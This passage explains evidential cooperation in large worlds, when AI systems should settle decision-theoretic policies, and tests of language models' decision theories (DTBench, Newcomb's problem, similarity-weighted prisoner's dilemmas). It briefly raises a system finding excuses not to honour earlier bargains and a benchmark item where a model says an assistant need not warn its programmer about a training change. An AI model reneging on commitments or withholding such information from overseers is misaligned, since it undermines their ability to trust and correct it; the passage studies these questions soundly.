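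Someone who accepts ECL in theory may still not know how to act on it. According to *Why I think ECL shouldn’t make you update your cause prio*, you would need to have counterparts with different values, find out what those values are and how common each is, and work out which concrete acts would serve them. Nguyen and Aldred hope to avoid some of this with a general commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who takes part. Agents with very different options could all make that commitment if it occurs to them and their situations are similar enough when they consider it.

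Estimates of what is at stake are rough. Oesterheld told Nguyen and Aldred that acting on ECL was worth about as much to him as multiplying by 1.5 to 5 the resources that he and correlated agents with his values have. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that working out what ECL recommends and getting it implemented might be 5–10% as valuable as solving alignment, but he later said that two of the figures behind this guess were too low.

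### Why some commitments might have to come early

Nguyen and Aldred give two reasons for developers to think about ECL soon. People may lose the chance to make AI systems cooperate in this way, because they build a system they can't control or because whoever ends up in charge isn't interested. They may also need to make some commitments early, since their influence over distant agents could decrease as they learn more. If the agent in the example learned enough to reduce its influence to a twentieth, compromising would be worth 30/20 − 2 = −0.5, so it would stop compromising.

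Most learning shouldn't have this effect, since Finnveden showed that, on average, only evidence about the others' choices or their effects lowers an agent's influence. An AI system can't observe distant civilizations directly, but it might simulate how they develop, or work out in detail what agents like itself would decide. Nguyen and Aldred expect that anyone working on ECL will have to consider when to stop learning about other civilizations.

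With ECL alone, any hurry to settle a policy comes from what the agent is about to learn. Unlike drivers in Chicken, agents are not trying to commit before each other. According to one reply under the FAQ, the idea of a commitment race makes little sense in this case.

In the comments, Nguyen worries that before an AI system discovers ECL, it might do something that makes it less correlated with other agents. She suggests making such systems aware of the idea early. But she also says there might be no rush, because correlation or updatelessness may not work that way, or the loss may be negligible.

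### Whether a later decision can repair the loss

Nguyen gives the example of a bargain between civilizations that have not yet built superintelligent AI. Some will succeed in giving it their values and others will fail. The successful ones could spend part of their resources on the values of those that failed.

Suppose each civilization has an even chance of success, with success worth 100 to it and failure worth 0. A successful civilization can give up 5 to provide a failed one with 20, because the first resources spent on a neglected aim achieve the most. If all of them do this, each can expect ½ × 95 + ½ × 20 = 57.5 instead of 50. But once a civilization knows it has succeeded, it loses 5 by contributing and gains nothing, much like an agent that pays Omega the $100.

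Nguyen isn't sure whether people have to commit to this bargain before they know how alignment turns out. Perhaps a successful civilization would see that contributing had been the right policy and contribute anyway, in which case nobody would need to promise anything now.

Before a civilization knows whether it will succeed, it would expect contributing without having promised to be as good as keeping a promise to contribute, as long as similar civilizations do the same. But an updateful civilization decides using its current beliefs, so it won't contribute once it knows it has succeeded.

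Another commenter doubts that a later decision can replace a commitment now. Suppose your future self has a chance to do something much better for a broad range of values than for your own, and takes it. That may be evidence that others in his situation act similarly, but it doesn't follow that you or your counterparts are committed today. Your future self knows he isn't simply doing what is best by those broader values, and the commenter thinks that because of this knowledge, his act isn't evidence about your present state.

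You could try to change your future self, for instance by spending time among people with other values. The commenter has three worries about this. You might later reject the argument that led you to make an irreversible change. The more specific your method, the fewer agents elsewhere will face the same decision, so your choice tells you less about theirs. And the result might still fall well short of a commitment.

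The commenter thinks an idealized agent could change its values on the condition that it would change them back if the argument turned out to be confused. An AI system that can edit itself might come closer to this than a person can. But a successful system would gain 5 by deciding the argument had been confused, so it would need a test of confusion that didn't depend on whether it had succeeded.

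### Letting the system work out decision theory first

Developers could try to avoid this by giving an AI system a decision theory that favours ECL. Dai, commenting on the FAQ, thinks people are unlikely to solve decision theory's open problems well enough in the time available to trust a system with a theory they have specified. He would rather make sure AI is philosophically competent, then let it fully solve decision theory before it makes decisions as important as whether and how to take part in ECL.

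Nguyen agrees with much of this. She wants to prevent "silly path-dependencies", such as a system's decision theory depending on accidents of its training. She also thinks people might be more confident about how a system should act in particular problems than about any complete theory.

Dai's order of events protects against committing to the wrong theory, which could affect every later decision. It leaves open what the system should do about the facts it learns while it reflects. Some of them could matter a great deal, because working out what any good reasoner would decide is also a way of finding out what distant reasoners have decided. If learning this ends the system's influence over them, it will finish reflecting with a better theory but less to gain from applying it, unless the theory requires it to act on an earlier prior.

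### What each option forfeits and risks

We can use the twenty muggings to compare developers' options. Suppose a system has learned the results of four tosses from its training data, and will learn another six if it spends time reflecting. Under the prior from before the tosses, being an agent who pays is worth $450 per mugging. Assume that the system will pay in the remaining ten muggings, and that the predictors foresee this.

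| What the developers do | Value forfeited | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Have the system choose by policy as soon as training ends | $1,800 | It keeps any mistakes in the prior it had then |
| Let it reflect, then honour the bargains it would have made beforehand | $1,800 if the predictors foresee this, $4,800 if they take it for a refuser on the six | It finds an excuse not to honour them |
| Keep the six results from it until it has settled its policy | $1,800, plus whatever the results would have been worth in other decisions | It finds out anyway, or settles its policy in ignorance of something important |
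| Let it reflect without making irrevocable commitments, then act on what it has learned | $4,500 | A rival commits first |

Under all four options, the system forfeits $1,800 on the tosses in the training data, because its prior at the end of training already includes those results. To recover that money, the system would need an even earlier prior, which the developers would have to reconstruct.

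In this example, a system seems to lose little by choosing by policy straight after training, because its prior about coins is accurate. Doing so would be much less attractive if the system had to judge how many of its rivals were stubborn, or what they might consider fair. An open-minded system could add possibilities it had missed, but Macé and colleagues suggest that an early AI system might also hold arbitrary principles for choosing priors, which it would reject on reflection. In that case it would have to revise more than its list of possibilities. They don't give concrete advice to the people overseeing such systems, leaving that to future work.

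Keeping information from a system is simple in the example, because the developers know which six facts to hide. In practice, they would have to guess which facts matter to predictors and remove everything that implies them. Restricting what the system computes may be more practical. For example, developers could prevent it from simulating a particular rival until it has decided how to deal with that rival.

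Banning irrevocable commitments during reflection protects the system from its own early mistakes, but a rival that knows about the ban can safely commit before the system is free to respond. How much the system loses this way depends on the rival. The predictors in the muggings act the same way whether or not the system has bound itself, so the system loses nothing there from the ban alone. The $2,700 difference from the first option comes from acting on the six results afterwards.

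Developers could therefore combine the bar with a plan to honour earlier bargains. If others can foresee that the system will carry out this plan, it forfeits only $1,800 and can still correct its prior. This seems the best available choice when nobody is racing to commit. The system must be able to use what it learns about the errors in its prior while ignoring what it learns about particular tosses. Its developers also need a way to know that it will honour the bargains once it has a reason not to.

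### What is rational, what to build and what systems will adopt

Sylvester Kollin distinguishes between which decision theory is rational, which one people should build into AI systems, and which one those systems will adopt. The answers can differ. A developer might think that refusing to pay Omega is rational and still build a system that pays, because before the coin toss the developer expects to profit from having one. Another might think updateless choice is rational but decide against building it into a system whose prior nobody understands.

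Training could also give a system a decision theory that nobody chose. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that a language model, Kimi K2.6, favoured CDT more after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. This is possibly because, for any given chance that the twin cooperates, the model earns more in attempts where it defects than in those where it cooperates, so the training reinforces defection. The post calls for measurements in more realistic settings and studies of how to counteract the effect.

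### What tests of language models have measured

In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a study based on a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026), models that reasoned better about decision theory were more likely to take one box, as were models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. In June 2025, a forum user gave Newcomb's problem to the models then available, and they all took one box.

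The 2026 post repeated the test on newer models, changed the payoffs to see whether the models still preferred one box, and added the Smoking Lesion. In that problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a hidden condition causes both. Most people agree that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. The models took one box and smoked. Taking one box doesn't fit CDT, but both answers fit EDT if the smoker already knows she wants to smoke, since smoking then gives her no further evidence that she has the condition. An updateless agent could give the same answers, so these problems don't show whether a model is updateless.

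DTBench, created at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is a more detailed test. According to Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have an objectively correct answer, for instance about what an agent using a given theory would do. The other 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box.

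The correlation between models' scores on the first group and their preference for answers that conflict with CDT is about 0.8 across developers and 0.97 among Anthropic's models alone. The cause is unclear. When asked outright, models typically say they prefer functional or updateless theories to updateful EDT, but this doesn't show that they would pay after seeing a coin land against them.

Emery Cooper, who independently checked the DTBench questions, reviewed the ones where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. She set aside 16 responses to questions that also measure something else. In one such question, quoted in the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent behave more in line with CDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus answered "no" all four times, which counts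 as favouring CDT, although a model could give that answer for other reasons.

Updateful EDT, updateless EDT and functional decision theory agree on 13 of the 17 questions that remained. Only 2 are questions where updateful EDT disagrees with the other two theories. So most of the model's departures from EDT had nothing to do with whether it was updateless. These counts leave out any questions on which Opus fully agreed with EDT, so they aren't totals for the whole benchmark.

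In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers per model at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
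|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%, then a sharp change to full cooperation by 60–80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0%, then a gradual rise to full cooperation by 60–80% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, full cooperation by 60–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

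The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. An automated judge checked the reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. As similarity rose, the models more often argued that similar reasoners will reach the same decision, doing so in up to 96% of cases. They rarely expressed concern for the players' total welfare. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, even at 100% similarity.

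Kundu and colleagues also formalize this reasoning. Players in a symmetric game are in a similarity equilibrium if none would gain by switching strategy, assuming the other would make the same switch with probability b. At b = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's strategy as fixed. At b = 1, the players must choose the strategy that is best if everyone follows it. In the earlier game where paying $1 sends a copy $3, mutual payment is an equilibrium when 3(1 − b) ≤ 2, so b must be at least one third, the same threshold that an EDT agent's influence over the copy had to exceed.

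The models were worse at judging similarity than at using it. Gemini and Claude responded even to random similarity scores, and models that compared their own reasoning with another model's systematically rated the two as highly similar. A system that overestimates its similarity to others will also overestimate its influence over them, and may make sacrifices for distant agents who make none for it.

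In these prisoner's dilemmas, a model learned how similar the other player was but not what that player had chosen. The results therefore show how models respond to possible correlation, but not whether they would keep to a policy after learning a fact that removes its benefit. As far as is known, the two questions on Cooper's list come closest among these tests to a late adopter's choice. A direct test could present the same model with counterfactual mugging before the coin toss and again after it loses, and vary how accurately Omega predicts its answer.

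Anthropic (2026) uses DTBench in its index of conceptual reasoning but leaves out the 130 attitude questions, so a model's score doesn't depend on which theory it favours. No developer appears to have published a statement on when a model should settle its policy or which prior it should use.
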